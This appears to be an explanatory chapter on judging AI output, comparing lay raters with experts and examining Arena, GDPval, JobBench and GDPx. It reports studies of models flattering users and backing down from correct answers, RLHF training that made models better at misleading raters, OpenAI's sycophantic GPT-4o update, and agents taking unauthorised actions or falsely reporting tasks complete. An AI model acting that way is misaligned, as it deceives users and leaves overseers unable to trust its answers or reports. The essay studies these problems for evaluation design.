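Models are also fairly good at presentation, so a rater who goes by presentation is judging them where they are strongest. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) had models predict what users would want from an answer. The strongest model's predictions covered only about 40% of what users had said they wanted. Models predicted wishes about organisation and presentation better than wishes about practical detail or compliance with rules. Users were also more satisfied with the organisation and presentation of the answers than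 with their practical detail or compliance, so at least some practical shortcomings were visible to them.

### Answers that agree with the user

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often backed down. One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

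Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the data that developers used to train such assistants. They had a language model describe pairs of answers that people had compared, and checked which qualities predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, though no single quality changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage. But people, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, especially when the user's misconception was hard to spot.

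The assistants in that study are obsolete, but later work has confirmed the preference. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 newer models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the agreeable replies higher and were more willing to use that AI again.

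This is stronger evidence than the training data because the experimenters varied how agreeable the replies were. But an answer should agree with a user who is right, so a test of sycophancy needs cases in which the user is wrong or has told only one side of the story.

### Expectations of the system

Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a system before they use it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 online workers use one of six GPT or Claude models. An introductory page gave two thirds of them a false description of their model, which led some to think it was better than it was and others to think it was worse. All the participants then used their model to recreate an image, write to a recruiter, and make up funny phrases from sets of initials.

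Before starting, participants rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average if it had been oversold to them and 4.79 if it had been undersold. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. How the model was described made no significant difference to the quality of the finished work, which depended on which model people actually had. People who thought they had a better model relied on it more, and on the last task their phrases were about twice as close to its wording.

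Morabito and colleagues also examined why people's impressions changed, using a standardised scale on which 0 means no relationship. The quality of the work predicted changes in perceived usefulness and ease of use at −0.01 and changes in perceived intelligence at 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. Whether the model had met expectations predicted the same changes at 0.47 and 0.50, respectively, and participants' growing confidence in working with it predicted them at 0.47 and 0.36.

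Those figures measure changes in impressions, so they don't quite show that users ignore quality. Someone who rightly expected a strong model and then got strong work has no reason to change their mind. The measure of quality was also noisy, which can hide real relationships. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, much as the human raters' scores correlated with one another. The simpler comparison is better evidence, because a false description changed people's opinion of a model and some of that change remained after they had used it.

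The paper extends its conclusion to public leaderboards, which is a stretch because Arena's votes are blind. Voters may still sometimes recognise a model by its manner, and hiding names doesn't remove their general expectations of AI. The result applies much more directly to customer surveys and to staff ratings of a tool that management has just announced. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that users' standards have risen, based on Arena models that are fixed versions, judged blind over many months. If standards rise equally for all models, the ranking needn't change, but voters should call both answers bad more often.

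### What happens when developers train on approval

Lay approval is a faulty measure of quality, and a developer who trains a model to win that approval can build the same faults into the model.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 20 contain errors that raters notice, and 20 contain errors that they miss. The raters approve of 80. Suppose that training on their verdicts then replaces the 20 rejected answers with 10 right answers and 10 that contain errors raters miss. The raters now approve of all 100 answers. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 70%, but the number of wrong answers that raters approve of has also risen, from 20 to 30.

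In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences. Raters had three to ten minutes for each answer. The training made the answers more convincing without making the model better at the tasks. Raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accepted as right, rose by 24% for questions about a long text and by 18% for programming problems. Raters with more time would have caught more of the wrong answers. The researchers already knew the correct answers for both tasks, so the raters' mistakes were not matters of taste.

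The later studies of sycophancy are consistent with this, but training on approval isn't the only cause. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in a model before it was trained on approval, and that training increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

The best-known case in a commercial product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

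OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, which score its answers so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

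Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Despite the testers' concerns, the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

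By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it adds that behaviour problems can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

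The case is good evidence that users in a test can prefer the worse version of a model. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused the problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures from the A/B test. The expert testers were experienced designers of AI models, so they were experts in how a model ought to behave, not in the subjects people asked about, such as medicine or counselling. Users noticed the fault too, and their feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. People can notice flattery after a few days, so measuring long-term satisfaction should help to catch it, though it would help much less with an omission such as a missing deadline.

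### Selecting models for votes

A developer can pursue approval without training a model for it, by making several versions and keeping the one that voters like best. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, some of whose authors had entered their own models on Arena, argued that private testing there let a few companies inflate their scores this way. Arena disputed most of the paper's claims.

Part of the dispute was over how many points luck could add when many variants are tested. The paper says in one place that testing 10 variants could add about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 could add about 50. Arena objected that these figures came from a simulation in which the critics had chosen the spread of scores. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as fresh votes came in. A rough calculation supports Arena. With 3,000 votes, the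 typical error of a score is about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. A lead of 11 points amounts to a win rate of less than 52%.

The critics also entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error. But a company that is allowed to discard the lower score still benefits from that error, at least until new votes correct it.

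Fresh votes can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. When the critics entered two different versions of another model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that helping companies find their best model is good, but whether it is depends on how well voters' taste matches the quality that matters. In a podcast interview that Willison quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank near the top. He said the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. Surge AI reports that when asked for the time, the tuned version replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't give the time.

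The paper also reports a training experiment. As the share of Arena data in a model's training mix increased from 0% to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions graded by an AI, with no human votes. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a gain on the leaderboard itself, though the paper reports a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard.

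Arena's and the paper's figures for open models are closer than they first appear. Arena rejected a figure of about 9% for the share of its data that went to open models, and gave 40.9% as the share of open models. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It lists models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release, until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for a lucky early score, but a company can still choose the version whose manner voters like most.

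Small margins between models add to the problem. The researchers who showed that a few votes could change the top of the ranking also tested MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, they had to remove 2.74% of MT-bench's ratings to change the leader, compared with 0.094% on Arena's image leaderboard. They attributed the difference to the questions and the annotators. A wider lead at the top would also make the leader harder to displace, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

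### Expert questions, unverified voters

In November 2025, LMArena started a separate leaderboard for difficult professional questions. A language model classifies each question by whether an expert is likely to have asked it, and about 5.5% qualify (*Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*). The top 30 models' scores span 84 points on these questions, compared with an average of 56 points in equally large random samples of all votes.

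Some models rank differently on expert questions than on general ones. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that, in data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 nearly tied on general questions, with scores of 1,460 and 1,465. On expert questions, Claude scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, a 105-point gap that means Claude should win about 65% of the time. These scores already include the style adjustment, so length and formatting don't explain the gap.

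LMArena attributes the difference to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but nobody checks who the voters are. One published example of an expert question is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory. A mathematician might ask that to test a model, but a student would ask it because they don't know the answer, and would then vote as a lay rater on a hard subject. Harder questions also give weaker models more chances to fail in ways anyone can see, which would spread the scores even if none of the voters were experts.

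LMArena supports its expert ranking by comparing it with the one in OpenAI's GDPval, where professionals graded the work. Five models appear in both, but LMArena doesn't know which version of Claude Opus 4.1 OpenAI tested. If it was the "thinking" version, the rankings disagree about only one of the ten possible pairs, and a random order would do at least as well about 4% of the time. If it was the other version, they disagree about three pairs, and a random order would do at least as well about 24% of the time. Five models are too few to settle whether choosing questions that look expert can replace having experts grade the answers.

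Arena has also begun to use evidence other than votes. Its leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, tracks how people respond to the work, such as whether they download a file, complain or try again. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Arena can collect all of this without asking anyone's opinion. Downloading a file is closer to accepting a deliverable than voting is, but Anna would also have downloaded the memo that omitted the deadline.

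### Mistakes and differences in what people want

Some disagreements between lay raters and experts involve no mistake. One way to tell is to give the lay rater the fact that the expert relied on and ask again. A rater who chose a reply that left out a deadline would surely switch after learning about it, so the first choice was an error by the rater's own standards. But a reader who prefers a plain short story to one that trained writers admire might hear all their reasons and still prefer it. In that case, the experts' preference reflects their own taste, and the reader has made no mistake.

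By this test, it is nearly always a mistake to approve of an error because one didn't check it, or to think more highly of the same model because of a false description. A preference for longer answers may or may not be a mistake. A beginner may want the long explanation that a specialist finds tedious, while another reader takes length as a sign of care and would drop the preference on learning that the extra paragraphs were padding. A preference for agreement is the hardest to classify. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day has a legitimate wish, but the reply that comforts them may also confirm a false belief about a colleague.

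Arena's votes mix many such wishes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) treats them as a blend of tasks, languages and user groups with different preferences, so the winner can depend on who votes. Suppose that engineers prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and novelists prefer it only 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, A wins 55% of the votes. If novelists make up 70% of the voters, A wins only 45%, even though neither group's preferences have changed. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the votes also reflect people's decisions to use Arena and to vote. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI similarly said that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

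A test designer can estimate how much of the gap between lay and expert judgments comes from lay raters' mistakes. Lay raters choose between two deliverables, read a short expert note about what each one gets wrong or leaves out, and then choose again. The share who switch is a rough estimate of how many were mistaken by their own standards, though it will be too high if some people switch only because they defer to experts. Including a few notes that raise trivial faults would show how common this deference is.

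## Choosing whose judgment to use and recruiting experts

Before choosing judges, a test's designer should write down the claim the results are supposed to support. Suppose a company wants to advertise an assistant that answers questions like Anna's. It could say that home sellers like the answers, that the answers meet the standard of a competent tax adviser, or that sellers who rely on them keep their tax exclusion. Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

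| Claim | What can support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the work | Ratings from people who need such work, on their own requests | Faults they can't see |
| The work meets a professional standard | Judgments from people who practise the occupation | Whether the client can understand and use it |
| The work achieves its purpose | A measured result, such as the tax that sellers end up paying | Which part of the work made the difference |

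In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to claiming that a model can reason in general because it scored well on graduate-level exam questions. Advertising an AI's tax advice as sound because home sellers voted for it would be a similar overreach.

Opinions from lay people or experts are weak evidence that work achieves its purpose. Lay readers rated AI summaries of medical research about as highly as human ones but understood them less well. A field trial that randomly assigns access to the AI provides better evidence. Even then, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), showing that access to the AI had an effect doesn't show that it would have the same effect for other people, tasks or versions of the AI.

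*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing, where possible, and using both domain experts' knowledge and affected people's knowledge of the consequences. For Anna's question, a tax adviser can say which dates a reply must contain, and home sellers can say how a delayed sale or an extra $37,500 in tax would affect their plans.

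### The case for users

The best argument for relying on users' judgment comes from web search, where only the person who typed a query knows what they wanted. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, collects ratings of results from the people who made the searches. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) used those ratings as the standard for judging everyone else's. Compared with Bing's ordinary crowdworkers, its best-trained crowdworkers were 19% more accurate, its own staff (mainly scientists and engineers who work on search metrics) 24%, and GPT-4 28%. Microsoft had chosen GPT-4's instructions based on how well the resulting ratings matched searchers' own, which helps explain GPT-4's lead.

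Hiring more raters doesn't correct a misunderstanding they share. Someone who types a bank's name into a search engine usually wants the bank's own site, but a thousand raters who don't realise this will all prefer an article about the bank.

Many lay raters aren't users in this sense. A crowdworker who rates the reply to a stranger's question has neither the stranger's purpose nor a professional's knowledge. The 24 raters in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022), for example, were students who had not come up with the search topics and were not experts in them. Their agreement was only 0.425 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the paper notes that the topics' originators might have given more reliable labels.

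Users also have to understand the work and live with its results. A correct care plan fails if the patient can't follow it. The abuse survivors who rated chatbots' advice often mentioned the danger of retaliation, which many of the answers had left out.

The argument for relying on users' judgment is much weaker when they know what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Thomas and colleagues admit that distracting captions or unreliable results can sway searchers, and that a search engine needs editorial input on topics such as health and finance. Bing measures accuracy against searchers' preferences, so its figures can't show how often searchers were wrong.

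### The case for experts

An expert can find a fault, such as the deadline missing from Anna's advice, before it does harm. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, add that experts look at different things than novices do. A novice who reads a reply about a medical condition may go by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right and whether the evidence justifies its confidence. Goldfarb and colleagues work for Forum AI, which builds tests based on expert judgment, so they have an interest in people accepting this argument.

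The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is valid when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Long-range political prediction doesn't meet those conditions, and experts do poorly at it.

Professionals may not get the feedback they need on credence qualities, because mistakes in these can stay hidden from them as well as from the client. A lawyer could leave the same useful clause out of contracts for 20 years without hearing of the consequences. Long experience is therefore weaker evidence of good judgment when the standard is professional instinct. The lack of feedback matters less when the standard is a written rule, such as the 24 months in Anna's case, because the expert can look it up.

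Experts can also mistake the customs of their profession for quality. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked dietitians what an AI's advice should contain. For a woman with Crohn's disease, one dietitian required a daily fluid target in ounces equal to half the woman's weight in pounds, a popular rule of thumb. A reply that based the target on how much fluid she was losing would fail this criterion, even if it served her better.

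Some experts also have a stake in the result, since they are judging a product that could take their work. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, reviews research in which people judged work more harshly when they believed AI had made it, and adds that this can happen whatever the work's actual quality.

Experiments on fiction have had mixed results on whether beliefs about authorship change people's judgments. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators judged identical literary features in opposite ways depending on whether they thought the author was human. But Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label, and found no systematic effect on average ratings. Neither experiment shows how a translator or tax adviser would grade work that might lose them clients.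 Hiding who made the work is easy enough to be worth doing anyway, although graders may recognize a model's style.

The organisation that pays the experts may have a larger stake in the results than they do. Goldfarb and colleagues compare AI companies that test their own models to firms that audit their own accounts. OpenAI ran GDPval and entered its own models, but it reduced one risk by making the experts' pay independent of how the models performed.

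### Criteria from experts, users and models

Experts and users can also write the criteria for a test, as physicians did for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. Szymanski and colleagues compared criteria from five registered dietitians, five maths teachers, five language models, and ten lay users who had previously had help from a nutrition professional or a tutor.

Each participant worked on three requests in one field, such as a request for breakfast advice or a hint with an algebra problem. They first read only the request and listed what a good answer should contain, which took about 10 minutes. They then read three AI answers and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding to their criteria.

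For the breakfast request, one dietitian said a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model generated a requirement for a detailed assessment of the added sugars but included no limit on the amount.

The table shows the average number of nutrition criteria that each person or model wrote, split into four kinds. The second figure in each cell is the number of criteria they added or revised after reading the answers.

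| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before / after | Lay users, before / after | Models, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Follow-up questions for the user | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Layout | 0 / 1.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.2 |

No lay user wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe. Before they saw any answers, the lay users and models also never required the AI to ask the user for more information, though the dietitians often required this.

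Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts focus on facts and long-term benefit, while lay users focus on usability. Their counts support the claim about experts better than the claim about lay users. After reading the answers, the dietitians wrote more criteria about understandable wording than the lay users did in both stages combined. In maths, however, lay users wrote more of these criteria than experts did.

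Reading the answers changed the criteria that all three groups wrote, and their criteria became more alike. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. The models rarely reacted to faults like this and tended to turn whatever an answer already contained into a requirement. People did this too. A criterion copied from an answer is a poor test of that answer, since the answer is bound to pass. Some of the experts' shift towards wording and layout may have happened simply because they had already listed the facts they wanted.

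The workflow that Szymanski and colleagues propose gives each group the job it did best:

1. Experts write criteria from the request alone, before they see any AI answer.
2. Models, also working only from the request, write basic checks that an answer covers everything the request asked for. They also help people turn vague wishes into statements that a grader can check.
3. Lay users add criteria about clarity and presentation while they try out the product, which developers usually ask them to do anyway.
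4. If there is money left, experts return to read the answers slowly and note errors and omissions.

The proposal is sensible, but Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether criteria written this way lead to more reliable scores, and they had only five people per group in each field. The models date from August 2024 and were given minimal instructions, so current ones might write much better criteria. For high-stakes work, the last step seems too important to be optional, because a dietitian who has read only the request may not think to forbid carb cycling before seeing an AI suggest it.

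### Who counts as an expert

OpenAI published GDPval's recruitment rules in unusual detail. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, fluent English, and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Applicants came through LinkedIn and similar sites or were approached directly. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The professionals who created the tasks had 14 years' experience on average. OpenAI recruited additional people as graders, who also filled in a questionnaire about their occupation, but the paper doesn't report their average experience separately.

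OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. According to the later version of the paper, from 2026, the rest had too little experience, so the low rate mostly reflects who applied. It doesn't show how many experienced people failed the interview or the quiz, which would be a better measure of how demanding the screening was.

Managers may be preferred as graders because they already correct other people's work, which is close to grading, but some of them haven't done the work themselves for years. GDPval's rules require a minimum length of experience but don't limit how long ago it ended. For tax or medicine, where the rules change often, a test designer should also ask for recent practice. Job titles can also be too broad. For example, a tax attorney who advises corporations may never have handled the sale of a home.

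Most of GDPval's experts lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, so their standards may not hold elsewhere. They earned at least $40 an hour, depending on occupation and experience. Low pay can skew a panel towards people with time to spare, who may not be the ones clients most want to hire.

### Screening for judgment

Goldfarb and colleagues call domain knowledge "necessary but not sufficient". They look for people whose conclusions others regularly challenge at work, such as analysts and investigators. Before joining a panel, candidates judge practice cases, some already scored and some deliberately ambiguous. Forum AI says it looks at how thoroughly candidates reason and doesn't require them to reach its own answers. This is a good policy if Forum AI keeps to it, because panelists chosen for agreeing with the test's designers will also agree with each other, which will make the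 panel look more reliable than it is.

A more direct test is to plant known flaws in sample deliverables and count how many the candidate finds. Suppose the test has ten flaws and the pass mark is eight. A candidate who finds 80% of such flaws on average would still fail about 32% of the time, and one who finds only half would pass about 5% of the time. So a short test keeps out most poor graders but also rejects many good ones. The designer could offer a second set of samples to candidates who narrowly fail. Some samples should have no flaws, or a candidate who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

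Even an excellent candidate may do careless work on a dull afternoon, so passing a screening test is no guarantee of later effort.

### Training and monitoring graders

GDPval's task writers attended live training calls on grading standards, model examples and common errors. Writers and graders were paid for their training time and could ask questions in office hours and online channels. Such training helps graders apply a standard consistently, but it can also teach them the designer's mistakes. An outside expert who reads the training material could catch some of those mistakes.

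While people worked, OpenAI tracked how long they took, and reviewers flagged submissions that looked careless. OpenAI sometimes offered bonuses for getting more done, subject to quality checks. Rewarding speed is risky when graders are supposed to find omissions, since a grader who stops reading early will find fewer of them. Mixing a few deliverables with planted flaws into the normal work would show whether graders were still reading closely.

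*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the order in which people see outputs can also bias their judgments. GDPval did not randomise the order of its items, so a grader's fatigue or growing familiarity could have affected some items more than others.

Using AI to check graders may change how they work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which some workers knew that an AI would judge their work and others expected a human. Those who expected the AI produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity, and they were more likely to use outside tools, including language models. The workers weren't expert graders, but a grader who expects an AI to check their written reasons might also be tempted to have another AI write them, and the test would then no longer measure expert judgment.

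Good graders will sometimes disagree even after careful training. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles individual cases, and if graders keep disagreeing over a criterion, the designers rewrite it. If the experts simply hold different views, a larger group considers the case and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The vote produces a usable label, but a 6-to-5 decision looks the same as a unanimous one. Publishing the vote count with the label would let readers tell them apart.

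## Choosing the tasks

Even the best graders can judge only the tasks in a test. A tax test made up only of home sales like Anna's couldn't show whether an AI can prepare a company's accounts. GDPval is a good case to study because it describes most of the steps used to get from the national economy to individual assignments.

### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: professional services, health care, finance, manufacturing, government, real estate, information, retail trade, and wholesale trade. They assigned each occupation to the sector where most of its members work, then took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages from each sector. This produced 44 occupations, so one sector must have supplied only four. Workers in these occupations together earn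 about $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that their budget could not cover every industry. A large digital occupation in a sector just under the 5% cutoff therefore could not be selected.

To decide which occupations were mainly digital, the team used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their duties. O*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 duties, each linked to one occupation, and the database includes ratings of how important, relevant and frequent each duty is. The Department of Labor gathers much of the data by sending questionnaires to workers at randomly sampled businesses. It surveys about 200 occupations a year, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) counts 912 with data from workers or occupational experts. A full round therefore takes more than four years, so the ratings can lag behind a job that is changing quickly.

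OpenAI had its GPT-4o model label every duty as digital or not. Each duty then got a weight from its three ratings, each divided by the highest possible value:

weight = (frequency / 7 + importance / 5 + relevance / 100) / 3

An occupation passed if its digital duties made up at least 60% of the total weight. The following example uses an invented occupation with three duties.

| Duty | Digital? | Frequency | Importance | Relevance | Weight |
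|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reports | Yes | 4.2 | 4.5 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Update records | Yes | 5.6 | 3.5 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Visit sites | No | 6.3 | 5.0 | 95 | 0.95 |

The digital duties account for 1.60 of the total weight of 2.55, or 63%, so the occupation passes. But the frequency rating measures how often people do a task, not how long it takes, so site visits could still fill most of the week.

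Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own past work and matched each one to O*NET duties. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the professional's own deliverable. The writers estimated how long each task would take a professional, and reviewers checked the estimates. Half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less, but the mean is 8.6 hours because a few take much longer, up to 605 hours.

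Before contributing, each writer had to complete a practice task to a reviewer's satisfaction. OpenAI's models then screened every submission for problems such as missing files or work that looked too trivial, though writers could overrule them. At least three people, and five on average, also reviewed each task. A generalist checked that it met the project's rules. Someone from the occupation checked that it was representative and that a colleague could complete it from the material supplied. A third reviewer then worked with the writer until the task was good enough.

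Most reviewers were task writers whom OpenAI had promoted for good work, so they knew the standard well but were unlikely to question it. Experts rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for representativeness. This is more reassuring about individual tasks than about the whole set, because 30 tasks can each be typical of a job and still all be of the same kind.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, an average over all tasks weights occupations equally, regardless of their contribution to GDP. Five tasks are also too few to support strong conclusions about any single occupation.

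### What the tasks leave out

GDPval covers work that a person can do alone at a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge (what experienced people know but haven't written down), personal data, proprietary software or communication with others. They told the task writers not to submit confidential material. When reviewers found some, the writers replaced it with realistic fictional material.

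Anna's tax adviser would probably rely on most of these. The adviser might open Anna's past returns in the firm's tax software, phone her to ask whether she had excluded the gain on an earlier home, and know from experience how often sales in her area fall through. A GDPval task would either include this information in the request or omit it. That probably makes the task easier than the job, since somebody has already asked the questions and collected the files.

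The 220 released tasks involve 208 of 1,470 O*NET duties (14%). The 1,470 are presumably the duties of the 44 occupations, since the whole database has more than 18,000. The tasks also involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%) and 25 of its 35 skills (71%). Activities and skills are much broader categories than duties, so a modest number of tasks can involve most of them. GDPval's claim to cover the majority of work activities refers to the broad categories, not the individual duties.

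The 14% figure counts every duty equally, whether someone performs it every day or twice a year, so the 208 duties could take up far more than 14% of the working week, or less. The released tasks don't test the other 86% of duties. That doesn't mean AI fails at them, but anyone who applies the score to a whole occupation is mostly extrapolating. This would be safer if the untested duties were a random selection, but many are probably missing because they involve physical work or other people.

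Part of the problem is that the professionals chose the tasks first and matched them to duties afterwards. People who write up their past work may favour projects that they are proud of or that are easy to turn into a task. A test designer could instead draw duties at random from the list, giving those that take more time a higher chance, and ask a professional to write a task for each.

### How much to tell the AI

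The expert graders called 89% of GDPval's released tasks well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. They called 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified. Yet Patwardhan and colleagues admit that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. The graders may have compared the requests with good instructions rather than with the ones they usually get. The review process also favoured clear requests, because a colleague had to be able to complete each task from the information it contained.

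To test how much the context in a request mattered, OpenAI wrote shorter versions of the requests, on average 42% as long as the originals. These left out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work from the shorter requests as worse, and the model struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

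The direction of this result is believable, but its size is hard to interpret. OpenAI tested only one model, which is now old, on an earlier version of the task set, so the win rates don't match the paper's main results. The paper also doesn't mention any professionals redoing the work from the short requests. Professionals might have done worse too, though at work they could have asked the client a question, which GPT-5 couldn't do.

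A full request makes grading fairer because everyone knows what the client wanted, but it can also do the hardest part of the job for the AI. If Anna's request had asked when she would stop meeting the residence requirement, almost any competent model could have worked out the date. A vague request, like those in Surge AI's tax tasks, tests whether the AI notices the issue, but the AI can then fail because it made a reasonable guess that the task's writer hadn't considered. The writer should check that a professional who sees only the vague request would think of the missing issue. Running each task in both versions would show whether an AI failed because it missed the issue or because it couldn't do the work.

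### Duties that workers want to hand over

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by economic value. They think this amounts to asking which workers AI could replace, and that test designers should instead ask which parts of their jobs workers want to be rid of. They started from WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation.

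JobBench has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Li and colleagues considered only occupations with an average rating above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and ranked them by total wages. Within each occupation, they kept duties that also scored above 3 and that they could turn into digital, gradable tasks. Wages therefore still influence the selection, and a score just above 3 indicates only a mild wish.

Li and colleagues use reporters as an example when they compare JobBench with GDPval. The duty that reporters most wanted to hand over was checking facts against reference material. In the GDPval task they cite, the AI turns a ready-made packet of sources into an article. In the JobBench task, it has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits, and identify the communities at high risk. The JobBench task seems closer to what reporters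 asked for. But GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, and editing is part of a reporter's job whether or not reporters want to give it up.

JobBench is also further from real work than GDPval in how its tasks were made. GDPval's writers adapted assignments from their own careers, while JobBench's annotators drafted sketches of tasks and expanded them with AI assistance. About 48% of the reference files in the harder half of JobBench are synthetic.

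Li and colleagues also ran several AI agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents together met more than 90% of its grading requirements. This removes tasks with faulty or impossible requirements, but it also removes sound tasks that are still too hard for every agent. JobBench can therefore rank current agents but is poorly suited to finding work that none of them can do.

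### Fields where AI might earn the most

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx*, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that choosing tasks by share of GDP or by O*NET is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the most capable models repay their cost. Their follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), adds that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. On this view, an average over the whole economy hides progress in the few sectors that matter most.

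GDPx therefore covers 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, alignment (making AI behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). It deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. According to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site, 14 specialised companies helped build its 206 tasks.

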